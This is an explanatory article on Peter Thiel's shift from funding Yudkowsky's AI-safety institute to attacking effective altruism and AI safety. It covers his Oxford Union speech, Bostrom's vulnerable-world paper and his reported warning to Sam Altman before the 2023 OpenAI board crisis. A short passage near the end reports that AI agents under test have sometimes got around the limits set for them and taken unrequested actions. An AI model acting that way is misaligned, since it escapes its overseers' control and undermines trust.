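# Peter Thiel's criticism of effective altruism and AI safety since 2022

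## Thiel's early support for AI safety and his turn against it

Peter Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and was the first outside investor in Facebook. For about a decade from 2005, he also gave money to a small institute, centred on the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that hoped to create an artificial intelligence smarter than any human and to make sure it was friendly. Since 2022 Thiel has become a prominent critic of the institute and of people who share its fears about AI, including in talks at Stanford and the Oxford Union. He reportedly warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about such people before the company's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Since 2024 Thiel has argued that people with these fears serve a coming world state, which he calls the Antichrist.

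### Yudkowsky, the rationalists and effective altruism

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky began publishing plans for a superhuman AI. At the time he wanted to hasten the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people take over invention and change becomes too fast to foresee. In July 2000 he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its field, now usually called AI safety, is research and advocacy meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including loss of human control.

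The rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think more clearly. He wrote most of it between 2006 and 2009 as a series of blog posts called "the Sequences", which he used to start the forum LessWrong in February 2009. The forum covered cognitive bias and probability as much as AI, but the institute openly recruited from its readers.

Effective altruism (EA) began separately, as a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The introduction to *Opening Keynote at the EAG San Francisco 2016* (Ord and MacAskill, 2016), a talk by two Oxford philosophers who helped found the movement, dates the EA community to 2009. Much of the movement's early effort went into fighting poverty in poor countries. Part of it later prioritized existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's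 prospects, and saw advanced AI as one of the main causes.

The two communities share people, donors and a worry about AI, but rationalists need not donate to charity, and an effective altruist can spend a career on malaria without having any view about AI. Relations were cool at first. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism, published a critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, giving $500,000 but recording "strong reservations" about the research. It has since given nearly $16 million, more than any other donor on MIRI's public *Top Contributors* list.

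Outsiders often treat rationalists and effective altruists as one group. A passage on LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, describes a single community whose members called themselves rationalists and "in later years, effective altruists". Thiel does much the same. In *Political Theology* (2024), a Conversations with Tyler interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he spoke of "an effective altruist, East Bay rationalist" as one type of person. The distinction matters when judging his claims, because nearly all his first-hand evidence is about Yudkowsky's institute, while his conclusions extend well beyond it.

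### What Thiel paid for

Thiel's support began with a fundraiser from December 2005 to February 2006, in which he matched donations to the institute up to $100,000. The institute raised the full amount, and Thiel joined its board of advisers a few days before the fundraiser ended. The first Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford University, took place that spring. Thiel and Yudkowsky set it up with Ray Kurzweil, the author of *The Singularity Is Near*, according to a passage from Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. The summit became an annual event for futurists and AI researchers and ran until 2012.

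Thiel did more than give money. He hosted the opening party of the second summit for about a hundred guests at his San Francisco house, where the interviewer in Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* first met him. At the 2009 summit he sat on a panel with Yudkowsky, and the moderator asked when each of them had realised that they wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel answered that once he had found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world", while Yudkowsky's reply began "Once I realized there was a problem". One exchange on a conference stage is weak evidence, but Thiel seems to have been describing a project to join and Yudkowsky a danger to deal with.

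Secondary accounts often put Thiel's donations at $1.6 million or more, and the institute's own records support that figure. MIRI's donor table, last updated in April 2026, lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, his charity. The table has no separate entry for Thiel himself, so it is unclear whether the sum includes gifts he made in his own name before the foundation began donating. The totals for recent donors also include matching funds that their gifts attracted, and if the same is true for past donors, Thiel gave somewhat less than the amount listed. Either way, he was a major backer by the standards of the time. His foundation's total is more than four times that of the next largest donor MIRI lists as a past supporter, and almost equal to that of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype developer, who has continued to give.

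Thiel had less contact with effective altruism itself. He spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013 and for many years funded Leverage Research, a group on the edge of the same scene, according to the introduction to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a transcript of a later interview. Holly Morgan, who had helped to build two of the movement's early organisations, gave a first-hand account of the talk in *Effective Altruism Summit*. She reported that Thiel argued that the world needs new technology more than it needs globalisation, by which he meant copying useful things that already exist. Morgan asked him why technological progress is good at all, given for instance that it has made factory farming possible. He answered that moving resources from globalisation to technology would benefit everyone, including the developing world.

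The remark implicitly criticized his audience, whether or not he meant it to. Many effective altruists then spent their money on distributing cheap, proven remedies in poor countries, which is copying in exactly his sense. The talk followed from his wider view that progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about the 1970s. It suggests that he and the movement had different priorities well before he criticized it publicly.

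The most consequential result of these contacts was probably Thiel's investment in the London AI company DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, one of its co-founders, met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference and won his backing there, according to LittleSis. According to an abstract of Hagey's *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Yudkowsky helped connect the company with Thiel. In both accounts, a conference funded by Thiel and run by Yudkowsky, who was already worried about AI, helped to finance one of the companies that went on to build it. Thiel later also put money into OpenAI.

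### His account of the break

Thiel described his disillusionment at least twice within a few months. He did so in a talk called "The End of the Future", which the schedule of Stanford's *Academic Freedom Conference* (2022) lists for the morning of 4 November 2022, and again in a speech at the Oxford Union in January 2023. The blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the relevant passage of the Oxford speech.

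The two versions are nearly the same in substance. Thiel said that in the early 2000s, people around the Singularity Institute thought AI was dangerous but still told a hopeful story about it, in which hard work would make it friendly. He remembered the institute as wanting faster progress. Around 2015 he was back in touch with many of these people, and they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as they had before. In his view, the group had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp", a reference to the yearly festival in the Nevada desert. They had gone from transhumanism, the hope of using technology to outgrow human limits, to something "Luddite", his word for anyone who wants to slow or stop technology out of fear of it. His suspicion was finally confirmed, he said, when Yudkowsky declared in an April 2022 post that humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI with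 human interests.

Did the institute really set out to build AI? It did. Timelines reproduces the statements of purpose from its tax filings, and they change in a way that fits part of Thiel's story:

| Years | Stated purpose, in brief |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, self-modifying general AI and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI; improve humanity's odds of surviving future technology |
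| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact; build one "as necessary" |

Thiel's belief that he had been paying people to build AI was reasonable. When he made his first gift, building AI was the institute's only official purpose. By 2013 its statement of purpose mentioned this only in the last clause, as a fallback. As late as 2014–15, a speaker's biography of Thiel at SMU, a university in Dallas, described him as funding the institute's "artificial intelligence research" and did not mention safety.

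Yudkowsky changed his own mind in two steps, which do not match Thiel's dates so neatly. Between 2000 and 2003, he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Until then he had mainly wanted to speed up the development of superintelligence. *Creating Friendly AI*, his long treatment of the problem, came out in 2001, more than four years before Thiel's first gift. Later, he lost hope that anyone would solve the problem in time. He made this fully public only in 2022, with the April post and then a June essay, "AGI Ruin", on the many ways artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas) could end in catastrophe. He now calls for an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence.

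Thiel provided all of his funding in the years when Yudkowsky thought the danger was real and the problem solvable. The fear was there from the start, and Thiel does not deny it. At Stanford he went further, granting that the danger had perhaps been in the logic of the whole project for decades and that people had avoided looking at it. He objects to the conclusion they eventually drew.

The date is the weaker part of his account. In 2015 the institute was not campaigning to halt AI, and its stated purpose still allowed for building one. But it had changed how it worked. It had sold the summits to another organisation in 2012 and announced in 2013 that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. A donor who had known it through parties and conferences might well have taken this for a loss of drive. Nate Soares, who became executive director in June 2015, saw the period differently.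 He later described a conference in January of that year as the "turning point" at which leading academics began to attend to AI risk. "Luddite" fits what Yudkowsky has advocated in recent years much better than what his institute was doing when Thiel lost patience with it.

Hindsight may also have shaped Thiel's account, since he gave it seven years after the events, when he already knew of the April 2022 post. Timelines records that his funding ended in 2015, which supports his account of a break that year but doesn't show the reason for it.

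### FTX and ChatGPT

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, helped change the context for such criticism. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's leading donors and its most famous example of someone who got rich in order to give. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The movement lost a great deal of money, and its reputation suffered even more. MIRI itself had received comparatively little from Bankman-Fried's businesses. Its donor list shows $132,226 from his trading firm, Alameda Research, about a twelfth of what the Thiel Foundation gave in total.

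On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then, people had debated whether advanced AI might escape human control mostly in places like LessWrong. Within months, newspapers and governments were discussing it too. Yudkowsky, who had written for a small readership for two decades, began to reach a much larger one.

Thiel's criticism of effective altruism predates the FTX scandal. He gave the Stanford talk a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy and almost four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and he told the same story in the Oxford version. The two events may have made audiences more receptive to his criticism.

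Thiel also does not seem to have used FTX or Bankman-Fried as an argument against the movement since. In 2024 he instead criticized effective altruists and rationalists for despairing of human reason. He compared them, in conversation with Cowen, to Calvinists, who he said believe humans are too depraved to think straight. He said the rationalists present themselves as pure reasoners, but inwardly "it's all just spaghetti code", a programmer's term for tangled code, and the most they can hope for is to be a little less wrong.

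*Thiel on AI & Racing with China* contains an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan in which Thiel was more direct and more generous. "I don't like the Effective Altruist people, I don't like the luddites," he said, but he added that this time they were winning the arguments. He accepted a good part of their case and acknowledged that, like them, he thought a company promising to develop AI ethically and with restraint was more likely to be putting out propaganda and cutting corners. He disagreed with their remedy, global regulation, which he said "sounds even worse" than the danger.

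## The Oxford Union speech and the charge of Luddism

On Monday 16 January 2023 Thiel opened the bicentenary year of the Oxford Union, a student debating society, with a speech defending what he called "anti-anti-anti-anti-classical liberalism". He called stagnation the greatest crisis of the time and blamed it on universities, environmentalism and the establishment, according to *Peter Thiel bashes “Greta and the autistic children’s crusade” at Oxford Union* (2023), a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. He first mentioned AI risk 19 minutes and 40 seconds into the 27-minute speech, according to LessWrong readers in the discussion thread *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*.

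### From stagnation to fear

Danforth's *Peter Thiel's Oxford Union Speech (2023)*, a hostile but detailed blog review, treats the talk as a remake of the one Thiel had given at Stanford two months earlier and follows the argument through both. Thiel started with the stagnation, saying that younger generations live worse than their parents did and that even computer science has shrunk to a "narrow cone" of information technology. He thought the decline was easy to see in the humanities but harder to see in the sciences, where each field is so specialised that its members can dismiss any critic as an outsider.

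Thiel then told the audience that the single answer to why universities had stalled was something like "science and technology are just too dangerous". Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, quoted the line in his reply, *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world* (2023). By Thiel's account, this fear took hold in the 1960s and 1970s and never lifted. One of his examples was the murderer Charles Manson, who in his telling felt free to kill because the world was about to end anyway. Another was the mRNA vaccines against Covid. Thiel said nobody will hold a parade for their inventors, because the same science makes people think of tampering with DNA.

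In the passage transcribed in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends*, Thiel says that around 2003 people already had misgivings about biotechnology, rockets and nuclear power, but not yet about AI. The change he saw at Yudkowsky's institute mattered so much to the speech because, if even the people most excited about AI now wanted to slow it down, fear had spread to the last field that was still advancing.

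In May 2013 Thiel took part in an earlier Oxford Union debate, on whether the growth crisis resulted from "decades of technological stagnation in a risk-averse society", according to the University of Oxford's listing, *Peter Thiel*. He was still funding the institute then. He seems to have later fitted AI safety into an explanation for stagnation he already had.

### "Death with Dignity"

One of the two texts Thiel used as evidence about AI was Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, whose title announced MIRI's new "Death With Dignity" strategy. Thiel read out the summary, in which Yudkowsky writes that humanity won't even try very hard to solve the alignment problem and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. Thiel added that people who won't try very hard don't deserve much dignity. At Stanford he had compared the advice to handing out Kool-Aid, an allusion to the 1978 mass suicide of the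 Peoples Temple cult.

The rest of the post is hard to reconcile with that comparison, because Yudkowsky gives "dignity" a technical meaning. He measures it by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity, so raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000 adds as much as raising it from a half to two thirds. Someone who gives up adds none, and Yudkowsky explicitly rejected the idea that dying with dignity meant accepting death and abandoning a hopeless fight.

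Yudkowsky published the post on 1 April, but only the title and the closing answer were jokes. He meant the pessimism, and he admitted in the post that he was now trying a little less hard than before, so Thiel was right to hear despair in it. Danforth suggested that the whole post might have been an April Fools' joke, which would have made it an embarrassing choice for two speeches.

Thiel had less basis for treating Yudkowsky's post as proof of Luddism. Yudkowsky did not ask anyone in the post to halt AI. He argued that restraint by a few companies would achieve almost nothing, because if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He later campaigned for an international halt, which would have been much better evidence for Thiel's charge.

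### Bostrom's four measures

Thiel's other text was by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning physics would not have kept the method secret for long, and among millions of people a few would have used the bomb.

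Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no world institution can reliably stop states from doing so, and people have widely varying motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

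Four possible escapes follow from this definition. One could stop technology from developing, or one could change any of the three parts of the default condition. Bostrom lists all four and then assesses them:

| Possible measure | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Restrict technological development | Unrealistic as a general halt, and so costly that it would itself be an existential catastrophe; delaying especially dangerous technologies makes sense |
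| Ensure that there is no large population with the normal human range of motives | Hard to do, and very partial protection at best |
| Extremely effective preventive policing | Needed for general protection against individuals and small groups; no overall verdict on whether it is desirable |
| Effective global governance | Needed for general protection against conflict between states; no overall verdict on whether it is desirable |

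At Stanford, Thiel presented this list as Bostrom's four-part programme for stabilizing the world. He read the items almost word for word and joked that the second sounded incompatible with diversity. Bostrom was also his last target in Oxford, and a reader in the LessWrong thread complained that Thiel had "grossly misquoted" the paper. If he read the same list there, he didn't misquote it, but the complaint is partly right because he presented a list of logical possibilities as a list of demands. On the first item, Bostrom shares Thiel's concern, since he says a general halt would bring the catastrophe of "permanent stagnation". The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher’s newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) had already read the list in a similar way. It called the four measures "terrifying" and described them as a surveillance state and a one-world government, although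 it added that Bostrom was not endorsing the hypothesis as correct.

Thiel's alarm about policing and global governance has more basis. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones that software monitors in real time. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He argues that such a system might have to be in place before the danger appears, because a black ball could leave only days to react. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis alone goes, a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone else would be enough. He concludes that the hypothesis gives some reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, but leaves open whether that reason outweighs the objections.

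Bostrom also names the objections, including that a world government captured by a bad ideology could mean "game over for political progress". So he and Thiel see the same two dangers. Thiel, who ended the speech by linking world government to the Antichrist, thinks world government is the worse one, and Bostrom declines to say. For the near term, Bostrom suggests much smaller steps, such as background checks in some biological laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials. His examples are mostly nuclear and biological. He mentions AI only briefly as a possible black ball, so the paper is rather indirect evidence about people who worry about AI.

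A second complaint in the same thread, that Thiel gave no argument about AI risk itself, is fair. In the passage on Yudkowsky he described a change of mood and read out a gloomy text, but he never said why a superhuman AI would be safe. At Stanford he had even given an argument for the opposite view, saying that anyone who takes Darwin or Machiavelli seriously should expect never to know whether such a machine was really on humanity's side. Thiel could answer that he was explaining a culture and had no need to settle an engineering question. But calling that culture Luddite is a criticism only if its fear is excessive, and that depends on how dangerous AI is.

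One reader in the thread tried to supply the missing argument. He wrote that engineers have always built things first and dealt with the side effects along the way, and that current language models were far less dangerous than experiments that make viruses more infectious. Another replied that advocates of those experiments, or of new nuclear weapons, could say the same. They disagree about whether people will get a second chance after a serious failure. People do with most technologies, but Yudkowsky thinks they would not with a superintelligence, and Thiel does not address this in his speech.

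### Did fear cause the slowdown?

Thiel dates the slowdown to about the 1970s, decades before Yudkowsky founded his institute, so fear of AI cannot have started it. The fear also didn't visibly hold the field back once it spread. AI advanced faster in the decade after 2012 than in any before it, partly through companies whose founders shared the worry. Thiel can still say that AI safety is a late symptom of an older timidity, which is closer to what he argued in Oxford, but the evidence for that claim would have to come from the other fields.

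Economists have argued that progress can slow without any loss of nerve, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in a 2020 paper by comparing the amount of research in a field with the progress it produced. They estimated that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips are a useful test of Thiel's theory because each researcher achieved far less than before, even though the field was well funded and hardly anyone feared the technology. Fear may have added to the problem elsewhere. Nuclear power is Thiel's best case, since public alarm and stricter safety rules did make American reactors slower and more expensive to build, but this doesn't show that fear explains a slowdown across the whole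 economy.

According to Danforth, Thiel said in answer to questions after the speech that the Luddites would fail because military competition would keep technology moving. If he was right, they are unlikely to be the people who stopped it, which weakens his theory a little. He did not recommend unlimited acceleration. He wanted a way back to a future that was "not dystopian, not Luddite" and led to neither Armageddon nor totalitarian control, but he didn't say how to find it.

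Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in Vox in March 2023. The centre's notice, *There’s no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world*, confirms that he wrote the piece. Belfield accepted that real wages for many British and American workers had stagnated since the 1970s, but he denied that timid scientists were to blame. He thought part of the trouble was that too much talent and venture capital had gone into online shopping, social media and surveillance, and he pointed out that Thiel had made his fortune from PayPal, Facebook and Palantir. This is a good jibe but an incomplete explanation, since Thiel could reply that investors chose software because regulators had made everything else so difficult.

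Belfield's main objection was that people who work on existential risk want to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, not simply slow things down. He called this "differential technology development", an approach Bostrom also recommends. His examples were a climate fund backing low-carbon steel and concrete, a start-up called Alvea that was trying to produce vaccines faster, and Anthropic, which he described as an AI safety company working on understanding and aligning AI. These are enough to show that "Luddite" is wrong as a label for the whole field. Anthropic has since become a stronger but more awkward example, because by December 2026 it offered the most capable public AI model, so people who began with a fear of AI had sped it up.

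Belfield's evidence that scientists are not too fearful is weaker. He said he often urged technologists to think about their responsibilities and did not typically find them too fearful. This is one person's impression, and he was not a neutral observer. He also wanted safety tests on high-risk AI, stricter rules for biological laboratories and international agreements, which would slow some work down. Thiel counts such rules as part of the problem. Belfield answered that technologies able to do great harm were already advancing faster than anyone could manage.

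### Zero growth and the size of AI

Thiel later made a better argument, which does not depend on the people he criticizes being cowards. He grants that AI is dangerous but holds that zero growth is more dangerous. In the 2024 Rogan interview (*Thiel on AI & Racing with China*), he agreed that AI built under military pressure and in competition with China would be "even more dangerous" than the kind its idealists had hoped for. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs the rest of his reasoning. Without growth, people fight over fixed resources, and AI appears to be the only near-term source of technological growth. Society should therefore accept somewhat more risk from new technology in exchange for more growth.

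Thiel makes a substantive argument about the harms of slowing AI, and he weighs risks as AI safety advocates do. But he has not shown which of the two risks is larger. Stagnation could plausibly lead to conflict, but the link is loose. By his own account the West has stagnated for about fifty years, and the great powers have not fought one another directly in that time. Slowing the most advanced AI would not necessarily end growth either, since businesses could keep finding uses for existing systems.

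In June 2025 Thiel told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that AI was roughly on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s and that without it almost nothing was happening. The Nation (2025) replied that he "still advocates a failed economic program" and that the deeper stagnation was in his own mind. But the estimate creates a more specific difficulty for him. A technology on the scale of the early internet can make some companies rich and raise productivity for a while, but it cannot wipe out humanity. If Thiel is right about AI's size, then Yudkowsky is wrong about AI, but the loss from slowing it would be only about as large as the loss from delaying the web by a few years. If AI is instead powerful enough to end fifty years of stagnation, the loss from slowing it would be very large, and the danger is much harder to dismiss.

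Thiel can partly answer this objection, because how much is lost by giving up a technology depends on what else is available. Even a modest source of growth is precious if it is the only one. This answer depends entirely on his claim that nothing else is happening. The internet boom of the late 1990s also took place in the middle of the period he calls stagnant, so he needs to explain why a second internet would end the stagnation if the first did not.

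His estimate is also out of date. By December 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved some famous open problems in mathematics. The dangers have grown too, since agents under test have sometimes got around the limits set for them.

Thiel can no longer use the comparison with the internet of the late 1990s to argue that the danger from AI is small. The early internet connected people who did the work themselves, whereas AI now does some of the work and occasionally takes actions that nobody requested. He may still be right that AI's effect on growth will be modest. Stagnation in his sense is mostly about energy, transport, medicine and wages, and proving a new theorem does not raise pay.

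## The reported warning to Sam Altman before the OpenAI board crisis

Days before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, Thiel reportedly warned him over dinner in Los Angeles that people who feared AI had become dangerously powerful inside the company. The board's only explanation for the dismissal was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

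### The dinner

The story comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, who told it in a newspaper excerpt in March 2025 and in her biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, that May. She places the dinner in mid-November 2023, when several board members were already holding secret video calls about removing Altman. Thiel was a longtime associate of Altman's who had backed his first venture fund in 2012 and later worked part-time at Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, while Altman ran it.

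According to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, Thiel told Altman that he didn't understand how Eliezer Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, renders the remark in *OpenAI #12* as "half the company believes this stuff", which omits the charge that Yudkowsky had programmed anyone. He also relays Thiel's claims from the excerpt that "the EAs" had "taken over" OpenAI and that the safety people would "destroy" it.

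Altman answered by pointing to Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had often warned that AI could end humanity and had left in 2018. Altman seems to have meant that the company had already got rid of its problem. *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, an unofficial summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, describes him in this scene as slightly dismissive and sure that he had dealt with his internal dissidents, but he was wrong about the dissidents.

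Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey interviewed dozens of insiders about the crisis. But the published summaries of her work do not identify who told her about the dinner or quote Thiel or Altman confirming or disputing it. Reporters usually learn what was said at a private dinner from someone's memory, so the gist deserves more trust than the exact words.

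Testimony by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, provides a partial check on Hagey's reporting. In October 2025, a lawyer in Musk's lawsuit against the company read him two sentences from the excerpt. Sutskever, who had not spoken to Hagey, confirmed that he had been waiting for a board that might replace Altman. But he denied her claim that he had expected the staff to cheer, saying he had expected no strong feelings either way. Since Hagey described the event correctly but was somewhat wrong about his state of mind, it seems sensible to allow for a similar error in her account of the dinner. Mowshowitz calls Thiel's story false but doesn't doubt that Thiel told it.

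Thiel and Altman remained acquainted after the crisis. Altman was on the guest list for a party at Thiel's Washington house just before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to the NZ Herald.

### What the board held against Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board controlled a profit-making company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted Altman out.

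Several of their reported complaints concerned safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to approve releases, and Altman told the directors that it had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt, also reports this. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. Later he reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had excused a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review. The company's top lawyer denied saying so.

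Other complaints had little to do with safety. Altman personally owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had not told the board. He said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. Keen On America, in the notes to an interview with Hagey, calls the fund a significant factor in the board's distrust because Altman had said publicly that he held no equity in OpenAI. Altman had also promised both Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research. When Murati criticized his management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her criticism with the board.

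The most serious charge against Altman involved Toner, who published a paper in October 2023 that criticized OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over it, which McCauley had not said. Mowshowitz thinks this lie alone required Altman's dismissal, since a chief executive who deceives directors about one another is trying to take control of the board that supervises him.

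Sutskever gathered the material in a 52-page memo, which he sent to the three outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo's main weakness was that Sutskever had believed Murati's claims without checking them with the lawyer in the GPT-4 Turbo affair or with several other people he named, as he testified in 2025. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

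Toner gave her own account in a podcast interview in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her saying that the board learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She also accused Altman of hiding his ownership of the fund and of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker obtained Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to Tech Brew, the reporters argued that OpenAI had systematically abandoned its founding commitment to safety as it grew. Amodei's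 complaints call for some caution because he runs a competitor, but they resemble those of Sutskever and Murati, who did not join him at Anthropic.

Murati repeated her main complaint at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, testifying that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But Musk was suing over OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

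### Half the company, the EAs and the threat to destroy OpenAI

Thiel's warning combined claims about what the staff believed and who controlled OpenAI with a prediction about what safety advocates would do. The evidence for these three points differs a great deal, so they need to be considered separately.

Thiel was largely right that many people at OpenAI took Yudkowsky's fears seriously. The founders started the company partly because they worried about dangerous AI. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in superhuman AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. That May, Altman and Sutskever both signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody seems to have counted how many employees agreed, so Thiel's "half" is a guess, to which Mowshowitz responded "if only!"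 Thiel's word "programmed" is harder to defend, because Yudkowsky wanted to stop the kind of work OpenAI's staff did, so even those who had learned to worry from him had rejected his main conclusion.

Effective altruists had real influence on OpenAI's board but did not control it. Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, received a board seat, which he held until 2021. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations. But Toner and McCauley were only two of the six directors, and they could not remove anyone without Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom was a known member of the movement.

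Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He also thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her. According to Mowshowitz, the board had earlier had nine members, most of them loyal to Altman, but Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. The two directors with ties to effective altruism had more influence in November 2023 because the board was smaller.

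The staff's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a takeover by effective altruists. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The letter is weaker evidence of their beliefs than it seems, because employees stood to lose a lucrative sale of their shares if the company collapsed, and someone could fear AI and still prefer Altman to a board that wouldn't explain itself. But if effective altruists had controlled OpenAI, the board would presumably have had more than a handful of defenders.

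The best evidence for Thiel's prediction that the safety people would destroy OpenAI comes from two episodes in Sutskever's testimony, both from the days after Altman's dismissal. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled Toner as the most supportive director. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

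Both episodes show that at least one director was willing to lose OpenAI as an independent company, but not that the board dismissed Altman in order to destroy it. The directors first made Murati interim chief executive, an odd choice if they wanted to close the company, since she had overseen its product releases. The immediate threat to OpenAI came from the planned walkout in support of Altman. The directors eventually gave way, and Mowshowitz thinks they did so to stop Altman and his allies from wrecking the company. The literal prediction failed, since OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026.

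### Was the dismissal about safety?

From the first day, reporters attributed Altman's firing to a dispute over AI safety. Fortune (2023), citing anonymous sources who had spoken to Bloomberg, called AI safety "central to the shakeup" and described a disagreement between Altman and Sutskever about how fast to sell AI products. In 2025, The Decoder treated Hagey's excerpt as further support for this view. Mowshowitz concluded from the same excerpt that the firing had nothing to do with effective altruism or existential risk. He thinks the board fired Altman for ordinary executive misconduct, and that Altman's allies spread the safety explanation to discredit the board.

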